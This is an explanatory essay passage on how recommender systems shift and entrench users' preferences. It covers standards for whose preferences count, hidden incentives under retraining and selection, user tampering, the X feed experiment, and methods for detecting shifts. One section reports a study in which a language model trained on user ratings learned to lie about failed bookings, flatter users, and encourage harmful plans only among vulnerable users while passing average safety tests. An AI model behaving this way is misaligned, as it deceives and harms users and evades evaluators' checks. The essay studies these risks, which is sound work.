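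A random feed is also an imperfect stand-in for having no recommender. It removes the recommender's selection, but people without a recommender would still find things through friends, newspapers and search engines, and few people choose what to watch at random.

### Eight answers to whose preferences count

The scores conflict, so we need a reason to prefer one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight possible standards for a system that can change what people want. It extends the Markov decision process so that how a person evaluates outcomes can change along with the state of the world. Each standard specifies which of the person's evaluations the system should try to satisfy.

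| Standard | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can favour making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early views, or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on improving on that development |
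| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how it develops | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, counting only the next step | Can still favour harmful influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One evaluation chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every evaluation the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

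In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but showing him some would turn him into a believer who wants more. He rates the first at −100 and each later one at +100, so the total real-time reward for converting him is positive from the third step onward. Under initial reward, the system should leave him alone. But if Bob was already a believer when the system learned his preferences, maximizing initial reward means keeping him one, even if he later has doubts.

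Retraining doesn't solve this. Carroll and colleagues observe that if a system has made Bob a believer and periodically asks him what he wants, he will ask to stay as he is. Here the shift is entrenched through stated preferences, whereas in the earlier examples it was entrenched through clicks.

Initial preferences can also be a poor guide even when nobody has done anything underhand. In an example borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that follows his initial wishes would push him into that life and keep encouraging him to stay in it.

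ParetoUD, the paper's own proposed standard, avoids choosing between a person's earlier and later selves. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if it does at least as well as inaction by every evaluation the person could hold. Among these policies, the standard accepts any for which every alternative that does better by one evaluation does worse by another. In Bob's case only inaction qualifies, because the original Bob objects to conspiracy theories.

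ParetoUD can still permit a good deal of entrenchment. In the two-video example, every taste in the first table scores both videos above zero. If inaction means showing nothing, which is worth zero, then "always show cooking" and "always show football" both beat it by every taste. Neither beats the other by every taste, so the standard accepts both and gives no basis for choosing between them. It protects people from a system that some version of them would reject outright, but not from one that replaces one acceptable life with another.

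Carroll and colleagues don't think formal analysis can settle the question. They show that if we replace the conspiracy theories in Bob's example with something wholesome, we find the influence desirable, even though every number stays the same. The numbers therefore don't capture what makes influence desirable or undesirable.

### Sour grapes and acquired tastes

Philosophers have long worried about judging people's lives by wants that those lives have shaped. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) starts from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If satisfying wants is all that counts, the fox loses nothing by going without, since it no longer wants the grapes. Elster thought this was a reason to doubt the standard. He called such wants *adaptive preferences*. They adjust to what is available without the person noticing, unlike wants that people deliberately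 cultivate or form by learning from experience.

A recommender's users resemble the fox in some ways. The cooking fan never decided to care less about football and wouldn't complain in a survey about its absence. But most users can search for football, whereas the fox can't get the grapes. The fox's preference also changes because it disparages what it can't have. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, exposure strengthens users' liking for what they are shown, and their liking for football declines only because the model keeps the overall size of their taste fixed. Someone who gains an interest in cooking without losing interest in football has not changed in the way the fox did.

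A good reply to the whole worry is that people often rightly endorse tastes they have acquired. Someone who grew to love opera because a friend kept dragging them along would not want us to judge their evenings by the standards they held before they knew what opera was like. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) argues that people can rationally work toward values they don't yet fully grasp, which would make little sense if their starting values were the final standard. Schools, music teachers and therapists all set out to change what people care about, and most of us are glad of it.

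This reply shows that a shift is not a harm in itself. The cooking fan in the table scores 0.98 and would have scored 0.99 as a football fan, and it would be odd to call them a victim over a difference of 0.01. Users' initial preferences have no special authority either, since they came from parents, friends and advertisers, and often from ignorance of the alternatives.

Users' endorsement of a shift doesn't show that it is harmless. Bob the believer endorses his new views as sincerely as the opera lover does, and if sincere endorsement were enough, a sufficiently thorough change could never be bad for anyone. Donald Bruckner, who defends many adaptive preferences as rational, asks whether people would endorse them on reflection. This test rules out some cases, such as a viewer who would be dismayed to learn how they acquired their tastes. But a system that changes what people want may also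 change how they reflect. Bob might reflect at length and still endorse his views, because he would be relying on what he has learned from conspiracy theories.

Experience of the alternatives seems a better test, since the opera lover has also known life without opera. But trying something can change a person's taste as well as inform it. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, seventeen football videos would make football the cooking fan's favourite again. If we treated preferences after such a trial as the informed ones, the cooking fan would prefer football, and the football fan would prefer cooking after a long enough trial of it. A short trial would change the user's taste less, but it might also teach them less about what they had been missing.

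If a user loses two hours of sleep a night to cooking videos, and would have minded that both before and after their tastes changed, they are worse off by either standard. The same goes for a person who spends money they need or acts on false medical advice. A company could look for such harms without deciding which of the user's preferences to go by, but it would have to measure sleep, money or health alongside engagement.

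## Can a stable system be manipulating its users?

A recommender that makes someone lose two hours of sleep a night harms them, but it may not be manipulating them. Manipulation usually suggests a purpose behind the influence, and it isn't obvious that a model that only fits its own data has any purpose regarding its users.

### The case for "no"

A myopic learner picks the model that would have done best on last week's clicks, which no model can change. Making users more predictable next month therefore doesn't improve a model's score. If users' tastes shift anyway, that is a side effect, and the model stays in place only because it fits the data.

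Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, define useful terms for this argument. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. It may fail to pursue a revealed incentive, for example because it has too little data.

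In the coin example, there is an incentive to steer because steering would improve on the stable model, but the incentive is hidden from repeated retraining. Krueger and colleagues think hiding incentives can be useful because it lets designers discourage a whole class of strategies, such as those that rely on manipulating preferences, without listing them.

They also distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to keep them the same. They often prefer having no incentive, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments. But a learner with no incentive either way can still change people by accident, as retraining did in the coin example.

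*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) objects to proposals for keeping recommenders myopic because accidental changes can also be systematic. In the later simulation by Carroll and colleagues, myopia weakened the shift but didn't change its direction.

The argument from myopia also covers only influence that is rewarded later. If a misleading headline gets a click right away, a myopic learner is still rewarded for using it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, think such incentives may partly explain the spread of clickbait and angry posts on social media, although supply and demand could also contribute.

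### Selection can reveal a hidden incentive

Companies often train several models, compare how well they perform with users, and keep the best. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this kind of selection can reveal an incentive that training hides. They used *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.

One test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own past self. Defecting raises the current reward by ½ but lowers the next one by 1, so a learner that always defects earns −½ per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperating represents changing the environment now to profit later, so a myopic learner should defect. The learners almost always defected without selection, but large populations often learned to cooperate when selection was added, especially when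 it was frequent. The rewards and the myopic training rule were the same in both cases.

In another test, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting just over 0.5 raises the expected squared error on the first from 1 to about 1.25 and cuts the error on the second from 1 to 0. Learners trained without selection did not do this, but those in large populations under selection often did.

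Even without selection, a myopic learner can sometimes behave as if it planned ahead. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, on the prisoner's dilemma and had it count only immediate rewards. It cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. The learner seldom changed its behaviour, so in its records cooperation mostly followed cooperation and defection mostly followed defection, which made cooperation look better than it was. A recommender that learns from its own logs could similarly credit today's video for a mood that last week's videos created. The result is fragile, though, because the learner always defected without a particular starting setup.

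Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender, a small neural network, learned to predict clicks and chose the top article. Seeing an article at the top made that type of user more interested in its topic. It also changed their loyalty to the site, depending on how much the topic interested them, and more loyal types visited more often. Twenty recommenders each had their own copy of the site. In runs with selection, copies of the most accurate recommenders replaced the least accurate ones every ten steps.

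Over 20 runs, selection made the predictions accurate sooner. It also made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further, and made the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. Better predictions don't fully explain the extra drift, because at the same accuracy, recommenders under selection caused more drift than those without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below.

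Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so the result shows how much selection can add to that drift but not whether real readers drift. Some of the change came from users who stopped visiting, and their leaving can make a site's audience more predictable without changing anyone's mind.

### Do engagement tests select in the same way?

An A/B test that lasts long enough could have a similar effect. Suppose recommender X gets 10 clicks per user every day. Recommender Y gets 9 on the first day and gains another half a click each day after that, because users are forming a habit. Over four days X wins 40 clicks to 39, but over seven days Y wins 73.5 to 70. A company that runs seven-day tests would choose Y even if every candidate came from myopic training and nobody at the company wanted to form habits. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the outer loop of retraining and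 tuning might favour manipulative long-term strategies that raise profits.

The comparison with population-based training has limits. A company tests a few candidates at a time, while the simulation repeated its selection every ten steps. The company also can't tell from a test result alone why a candidate won. Y's clicks might rise because users are forming a compulsive habit, or because they are gradually learning that its recommendations are good.

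In the simulation, each recommender had its own users, but in an A/B test all the users arrive with tastes that the current recommender may already have shaped. Testing can therefore keep an old shift in place as well as select for a new one. After twenty cooking videos, the user in the two-video example needs seventeen football videos before football is the favourite again. If the service shows one video a day, a football recommender would lose a seven-day test to the cooking recommender, although football suited the user better at the start.

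### A stable policy that plans to change its users

A recommender that uses reinforcement learning doesn't need selection to find strategies that change its users, because it already maximizes total reward over time. Mandal and colleagues' definition of a performatively stable policy doesn't restrict what the environment's states describe. The states can include a user's mood or beliefs, and the best policy may then be one that changes them.

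Suppose the user of a news app is either calm or anxious, and the app can show ordinary or alarming stories.

| User's state | Stories shown | Minutes read | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Ordinary | 5 | Calm |
| Calm | Alarming | 3 | Anxious |
| Anxious | Ordinary | 4 | Calm |
| Anxious | Alarming | 8 | Anxious |

With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping a calm user calm yields a discounted total of 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 minutes of reading. Showing alarming stories reduces reading from 5 minutes to 3 at the first step but raises it to 8 minutes at each later step, for a total of 3 + 0.9 × 80 = 75, so the best policy is to show alarming stories to everyone.

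To make the example performative, suppose users become somewhat numb once the app always shows alarming stories, so anxious users read for 7 minutes instead of 8. The company retrains on the new data. Making a calm user anxious is now worth 3 + 0.9 × 70 = 66 minutes, still more than 50, and anxious users still read more alarming stories than ordinary ones. Retraining therefore returns the same policy, which is performatively stable because making users anxious is the most profitable thing to do in the environment the policy has created.

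A myopic learner would show ordinary stories to calm users, who spend more time reading them than alarming ones (5 versus 3), and alarming stories to anxious users. That policy is also stable if we count only immediate reading time. Under it, calm users stay calm and anxious users stay anxious. If an earlier version of the app had made some users anxious, the policy would entrench that shift, even though a myopic learner has no incentive to create it.

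The app can follow either policy without measuring anxiety, as long as anxious users leave different click histories. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a recommender that learns to influence opinions it can't observe. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing among left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles, and its only feedback is which ones the user clicks. Based on some research on social media, the simulation assumes that articles from the opposing side make partisans more attached to their own side.

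The recommender learned a three-phase strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of its recommendations finding out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and spent the second half on left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom it couldn't polarize, it recommended what they liked.

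A rough calculation shows why this can increase total clicks. A strongly left-wing user starts out clicking 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, and the simulation caps click rates at 75%. Showing this user seven or eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses about two clicks. If those articles raised the user's click rate to the cap, the last fifteen recommendations would get about five extra clicks.

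Kasirzadeh and Evans used a learning method that provably approaches the optimal policy, and the same strategy of polarizing users emerged each time they repeated the training. The rules of their simulation don't depend on the policy, so an optimal policy there is performatively stable. But polarizing users brought little benefit. A simpler recommender, which chose at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned a similar total. The result also depends on the assumption that opposing articles repel people, and the evidence on that is mixed.

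### The verdict depends on the definition

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They find difficulties with each and don't settle on a single definition. Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a narrower concept, *user tampering*. It is *learnable* if a recommender can affect users' preferences and would get more reward by doing so. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same learning process would have led it to recommend if recommendations didn't affect preferences.

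We can apply these criteria to "always show cooking", the stable policy that a myopic service reached by mistake in the two-video example, and compare that service with the alarming news app, which plans ahead.

| Criterion | Always show cooking | Always show alarming news |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive: would changing users raise the score? | Yes, but it is hidden from the learner | Yes, and the learner pursues it |
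| Intent: does the system plan the change? | No | Yes |
| Covertness: are users unaware of it? | Probably | Probably |
| Harm: are users worse off? | Hardly, judged by their tastes | Yes, if they would rather be calm |
| User tampering: would the policy differ if it couldn't change users? | Yes | Yes |

The incentive row alone can't show whether a system is manipulating its users. Carroll and colleagues note that a system with an incentive to manipulate may never do so, and that a randomly initialized system could manipulate someone by chance without any incentive. Almost any recommender that can easily influence its users will have some incentive to do so.

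Intent is the clearest difference between the two recommenders. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They don't mean that it has a mind, and they still hold its designers responsible. One way to look for intent is to ask what the system would do if its actions had different effects. If celebrity gossip, rather than alarming news, made users anxious and kept them reading, the news app would switch to gossip after retraining. If cooking videos stopped changing users, the cooking service would only follow their current tastes and wouldn't switch to another way of changing them.

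Researchers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues cite a view on which a person manipulates someone by pursuing a goal while being reckless about the means. This might describe a company that keeps retraining its recommender, knowing that it changes people but not checking how. The cooking recommender would still have no intent, but the company could be manipulating users through it. The law is divided on a similar question, since market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

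Whether a system's influence is covert depends on what users must know about it. Most people who use a video service know that an algorithm chooses the videos, and many know that it tries to keep them watching, but few could say how it has changed their tastes. Carroll and colleagues think that covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, since influence that people know about and agree to is persuasion. But they see no general answer to how much a person must be unaware of. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a definition of manipulation that requires the system to covertly steer users toward an objective hidden from them. Under this definition, a service that openly says it maximizes viewing time might not be manipulating anyone, even if users don't notice what it does to their tastes.

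The cooking fan suffers hardly any harm as measured by the taste scores. Some influence that looks manipulative is even beneficial, such as a default that gets more people to register as organ donors but may bypass their judgment. Calling all intentional influence manipulative avoids the need to judge harm, but then a tutoring system that orders maths exercises to help students learn more would count as manipulative, even when they have asked for that.

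In the last row, the service counts as exploiting user tampering, even though it is myopic and would have got slightly more engagement from football. It shows cooking, but if videos didn't affect tastes, the user would still prefer football, and an accurate retraining would correct the mistake and lead the service to show football. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the definition for reinforcement learning, so applying it here extends it, but the comparison works the same way. It shows that the service depends on a shift it caused, but doesn't show that the service sought the shift.

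By contrast, the myopic news app doesn't exploit user tampering. It would show alarming stories to anxious users and ordinary stories to calm ones whether or not the stories affected their mood. The definition therefore doesn't cover a system that keeps people in a bad state because that state happens to match its predictions.

Both recommenders pass the stability test, but it doesn't settle any of the questions in the table. A stable system can be manipulating its users under any of these definitions, though the case for calling it manipulation is much stronger if the system plans ahead than if it repeated a mistaken prediction until it came true.

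### Language models trained on user feedback

Chatbots make some of these concerns more concrete, because they can lie, flatter and give advice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the model talked with users played by a second language model, which also rated the answers, and training made highly rated answers more likely. The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

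The safety-trained model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. It encouraged people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence, and agreed with political views, however extreme. When users were unsure about doing something harmful, it left out the drawbacks, which made them more likely to go ahead. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

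At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in therapy-like conversations vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity matched the original model's, so a check on average behaviour could easily miss this kind of harm.

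Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to prevent the behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the model trained on the filtered data stopped lying about successful bookings and instead tried to talk users out of travelling.

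This is evidence against relying on myopia to prevent manipulation. The conversations had only one or two turns, so the model had almost no future to plan for, but influencing the user earned it a better rating right away. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, training was unstable and harm wasn't much greater than in the short ones.

The experiment doesn't show a harmful fixed point, though. Williams and colleagues evaluated the version with the highest rating and didn't check whether further training would return the same model. Ratings can level off while a model's behaviour is still changing. The simulated users also didn't carry changed beliefs or habits into later rounds, so the experiment shows how a model can learn to exploit users who are already vulnerable, but not how it might create a vulnerability and entrench it.

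*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed real users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations. The changes were short-term, and the finding doesn't concern retraining. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed ChatGPT's flattery. Some attributed the flattery to training on human approval, and others thought the company had designed it to keep them engaged. Flattery that some users notice can therefore be covert for others. One user's comment, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it," shows that noticing flattery isn't always enough to resist it.

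The closest real-world example of the whole loop comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model for AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, the company collected conversations with each new version and used them to train the next. The main reward came from paid annotators' judgments of which replies were more engaging. Predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up helped select training examples.

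Meta compared each new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the eight versions it tested after the launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which measures how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, which measures how much those people used them. In a direct comparison, training on prompts from the latest model's conversations produced 10.6% more depth than training on older prompts.

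The characters were selected by how much real users engaged with them, but that isn't evidence of manipulation. Nie and colleagues don't report whether users' beliefs, moods or habits changed. The characters also became better at following instructions. In tests with mildly adversarial conversations, the share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between the second and eighth versions. People may have talked to the characters more because of such improvements. A week of engagement data isn't enough to tell whether that was the reason or whether users had formed a habit they would rather not have.

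Nie and colleagues call their process "fundamentally stable and convergent", by which they mean that problems such as needless refusals and a preachy tone tended to shrink over successive versions. The model had not reached a fixed point, since the fourteenth version still raised breadth by 8.8% over the version it was tested against. The data kept changing too. A model trained to predict annotators' preferences up to September 2024 was right 61% of the time on that month's live chats, but only 50% to 51% of the time on later batches, where guessing would give 50%. The published figures don't show how much of this change came from the users, the annotators or the chatbot itself.

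## How could an entrenched shift be detected or undone?

At a stable point, even years of logs can't show whether the model changed its users, because the logs agree with the model whatever its effect has been. In the coin example, at least three histories fit a record in which users with X = 1 click at the predicted rate of 0.75:

| Feature's own effect (μ) | Effect of the prediction (ε) | Click rate under the stable model | Click rate under θ = 0 | Induced shift |
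|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | None |
| 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 5 points |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 12.5 points |

The model θ = 0.25 is stable in every row. More logs from the same model would estimate the 0.75 more precisely but would never show which row is right. That requires variation in the model, the people exposed to it, or the time of their exposure. If the company gave θ = 0 to a random tenth of its users, their click rate would identify the right row immediately, because the coin responds only to the current model. But people can still be affected by an earlier model, and this test would miss a shift that persisted after the model changed.

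### Shifts that fade and shifts that stay

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) added memory to the theory by replacing the distribution map with a *transition map*. If the current distribution is d and the company deploys the model θ, the next distribution is Tr(d; θ). A *stable pair* is a model and a distribution such that deploying the model leaves the distribution unchanged and retraining on the distribution gives the same model.

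In one of their examples, geometric decay, the transition map is

Tr(d; θ) = (1 − δ)d + δD(θ),

so behaviour moves a fraction δ of the way toward its eventual response in each round. Suppose the coin's users behave like this, with weekly rounds and δ = 0.1, and the company replaces the stable model with θ = 0. The click rate for users with X = 1 falls from 0.75 to 0.745 after one week, 0.733 after four and 0.714 after twelve, on its way to 0.70. A company that ran the test for a week and took the result as final would estimate ε at 0.02 instead of 0.2.

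Averages can also mislead if some people react later than others. Brown and colleagues model a population in which one group responds to the current model, a second to the previous model, and so on. With three equal groups, only a third of the population has reacted to a new model after one round.

Their main assumption is that the next distribution changes by at most ε times the change in the current distribution plus ε times the change in the model. If ε is below 1, every model has exactly one resting distribution, which the population approaches from any starting point as long as the model stays in place. So if the company replaces a model and leaves the new one running, the old model's effects fade and users end up where they would have been without it.

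Retraining needs a stricter condition to settle, because the current model and the existing data can both push the outcome in the same direction. In a squared-error example, Brown and colleagues show that retraining settles only if ε is below ½, whereas the theorem for the memoryless case allows any ε below 1.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) does the same for policies. Each round's environment depends on the deployed policy and the previous environment. Under a similar assumption, the environment approaches a limit that depends only on the policy, and a policy is stable if it is the best response to its own limit. The paper compares retraining after every round, retraining only after giving the environment several rounds to adjust, and a new method that also waits but trains on data from several of those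 rounds. The new method converged fastest in the paper's simulations and is best suited to environments that depend strongly on their past.

Both papers assume that the influence of the past fades, so neither can show whether it does. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way in practice to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone to measure how sensitive it is.

Whether a random feed would undo the shift depends on how users are modeled. In Rossi and colleagues' model, the reader's opinion drifts back once the feed becomes random, so the current feed holds the shift in place. In the two-video example, the shift is stored in the user's own taste and nothing pulls it back, so even a random mix of cooking and football videos has no tendency to weaken the acquired preference for cooking.

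### Turning X's algorithm on and off

A field experiment on X found a shift that may persist in the list of accounts people follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users in the summer of 2023, when X let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. The researchers could measure the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off by comparing people who switched feeds with those who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

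| Outcome | Effect of switching on (standard deviations) | Effect of switching off (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All attitudes to policies and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
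| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction. For example, the share of people with a positive view of Ukraine's president was 7.4 percentage points lower. Partisanship and hostility toward the other party didn't change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests in its summary that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities.

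The overall index of attitudes rose by 0.02 when the algorithm was switched off, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 implied by the reported P value. It would have fallen by about 0.12 if switching the algorithm off had undone the effect of switching it on. A lack of data doesn't explain this null result, because the interval excludes a fall that large and the group that started on the algorithmic feed was about three times as large as the other.

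To find the mechanism, the researchers collected the posts that some participants saw and the accounts they followed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed more posts by political activists (27% of posts instead of 22%) and far fewer by news organizations (11% instead of 27%). It also showed somewhat more conservative content. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. X fills the chronological feed only with posts from followed accounts, so the share of posts by conservative accounts in these people's chronological feeds became 9 percentage points higher than in those of people who had never switched. The two groups did not differ in this way before the experiment. People who switched the algorithm off didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed, so any accounts it had led them to follow stayed in their feeds.

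Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no change in attitudes when users moved to a chronological feed. They also point out that a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook altogether did reduce political polarization. Leaving a platform removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm.

However, the experiment didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. It tested the two changes on different groups, and those on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it. Reweighting the groups to match on age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but the researchers say they can't rule out that people who want more control over their feed also react differently to an algorithm. The data are consistent with the change in followed accounts as an explanation but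 don't establish it, because the experiment didn't randomly assign follows.

The experiment also covers only part of a retraining loop. New follows presumably affect what X's algorithm later learns and recommends, but the researchers had no access to its training. They found an influence that seems to last, but did not test whether retraining reinforces it.

### Telling the explanations apart

Where a shift is stored determines which experiment will reveal it. Suppose each of the following tests lasts long enough for people to react:

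| Explanation | Newcomers start using the model | Long-time users stop using it | Long-time users stop using it and get their old follow list back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never changed anyone | No change | No change | No change |
| The current model holds the shift in place | Shift | Shift fades | Shift fades |
| Followed accounts store the shift | Shift | No change | Shift fades |
| Tastes or beliefs store the shift | Shift | No change | No change |

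The experiment on X rules out the first two rows for the attitudes that changed, if both groups would react alike. The data on followed accounts favour the third row over the fourth, but only the test in the last column could distinguish between them.

A *switch-back test* gives some existing users an earlier or neutral model. If their behaviour returns to what it was, and a control group that keeps the current model doesn't change, that is good evidence that the current model was maintaining the shift. If their behaviour doesn't return, the test alone can't show whether there was ever a shift. The best version follows the same people from before their first exposure until well after the exposure ends.

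A *holdout* keeps a random group of people off the model from the beginning. This gives the most direct estimate of an induced shift, since the difference between the groups includes any shift stored in people's tastes or follow lists. But a company can't create a holdout after the fact. Taking the model away from a random group of long-time users today would be a switch-back test, because those users have already changed. Held-out people are also influenced by friends on the platform and by videos that creators made for its algorithm, so the difference between the groups understates the shift. Holding out whole towns or groups of friends would reduce this problem.

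A company without a holdout can show random recommendations to new users. In the two-video example, new users would rate football above cooking, while long-time users would rate cooking far above football. This difference would be a warning sign but not proof, because people who join this year may differ from those who joined five years ago, and may arrive with tastes that another platform has shaped. If the company then randomly assigned new users to a random feed or the usual one, it would have a proper experiment, though the random feed would influence people too.

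Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method replaces some of this experimentation with estimation. It trains a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's current preferences, an assumed rule predicts choices from those preferences, and training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the real ones. To test a new recommender, the method simulates, step by step, what the recommender would show, what the user would choose and how the user's preferences would then change.

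Carroll and colleagues score users' chosen items by both induced and baseline preferences, and measure a shift by how much lower the baseline score is. They propose treating a large gap as a reason to investigate, since a shift can be harmless even if it takes preferences far from every baseline.

The network can only learn from variation in its data. If every record comes from one stable model, all three rows of the coin table fit the records equally well, and the network must rely on its assumptions to choose between them. Carroll and colleagues expect the method to work better with records from many different recommenders, which most companies probably have. Their tests used simulated users, so they don't show how well the method would recover real people's preferences.

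### How far can a platform move people?

An outsider can test the company's performative power, which measures how much its actions can change people's behaviour. Nobody can try every action, but Hardt and colleagues point out that the effect of any single action gives a lower bound on this power. They apply this idea to an earlier study of search advertising, in which an advert in the top slot got 0.0048 more clicks per showing than it would have got in the second, or 21% of the second slot's average click rate. Extending a result like this from single viewers to the whole platform requires assuming that what one person sees doesn't affect what another person clicks.

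Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured performative power without a search company's help. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly chose how to arrange the results for each search. Over five months and about 57,000 searches, moving Google's top result down one place reduced clicks on it by 42% on average, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. When the extension also added adverts or shopping boxes, the reduction was 66%. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that rearranging the results would have had no effect if stable preferences alone determined clicks.

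This is strong evidence that a platform can steer what people click, but the people in the study may have wanted the same things afterwards as before. To measure a lasting shift, an experimenter would have to record tastes or opinions weeks later. The definition allows this because the data can be anything the experimenter chooses to measure. Even that would measure power, which Hardt and colleagues distinguish from harm. They describe power as a potential for harm that can flag a case for investigation.

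A measurement taken today can also miss what a platform did in the past. At the start of the two-video example, one football video lowers the user's affinity for cooking by 0.037. After twenty cooking videos, one football video lowers it by only 0.004. An investigator who tested this change then would conclude that the service had hardly any influence, even though it had already transformed the user's taste. Similarly, in the X experiment, switching the algorithm on had a clear effect on people's attitudes, but switching it off had none.

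### Changing the model back

A temporary change of model can permanently undo a shift only if the system has another stable pair to settle into. The coin with memory has only one, so if the company deployed θ = 0 until the click rate fell to 0.70, ordinary retraining would then gradually restore both the old model and the old rate. To prevent the shift from returning, the company would have to change how it trains the model.

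The reader in Rossi and colleagues' model can settle at either of two opinions. Once a random feed has let the reader drift back to opposing the law, a recommender retrained only on new clicks will tend to favour articles against the law and keep doing so. A short intervention is therefore enough in this case, as long as old clicks don't pull the recommender back to its earlier behaviour. A random feed isn't enough for the cooking fan, who would need a run of football videos. On X, a remedy might have to change which accounts people follow.

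Penalties on preference shift, demotion of certain content and causal adjustment of the logs all change what a recommender shows or learns next. Dean and Morgenstern go further and make preserving the user's initial tastes the recommender's goal. They score it at each step by the inner product of the user's current and initial tastes, which is 1 if the tastes haven't changed.

Always showing the item closest to the initial taste doesn't achieve this. Suppose a user likes a certain mix of cooking and football, and the two closest videos are each 30 degrees away from that taste, one toward cooking and one toward football. If the service shows only one of them, the user's taste eventually turns the full 30 degrees toward it, and the score falls to 0.87 and stays there. Dean and Morgenstern prove that showing any fixed item other than a perfect match causes a loss that grows in proportion to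 time.

Their solution is to pick items at random with carefully chosen probabilities. In this example, the service shows each video half the time. With η = 0.1, a single showing turns the initial taste about 2.3 degrees toward the video shown, but the two videos turn it in opposite directions. On average, each showing multiplies the part of the taste along its initial direction, which the two videos share, by 1.075, and the part at right angles, toward either video, by only 1.025. Small deviations from the initial taste therefore shrink by about 5% per video.

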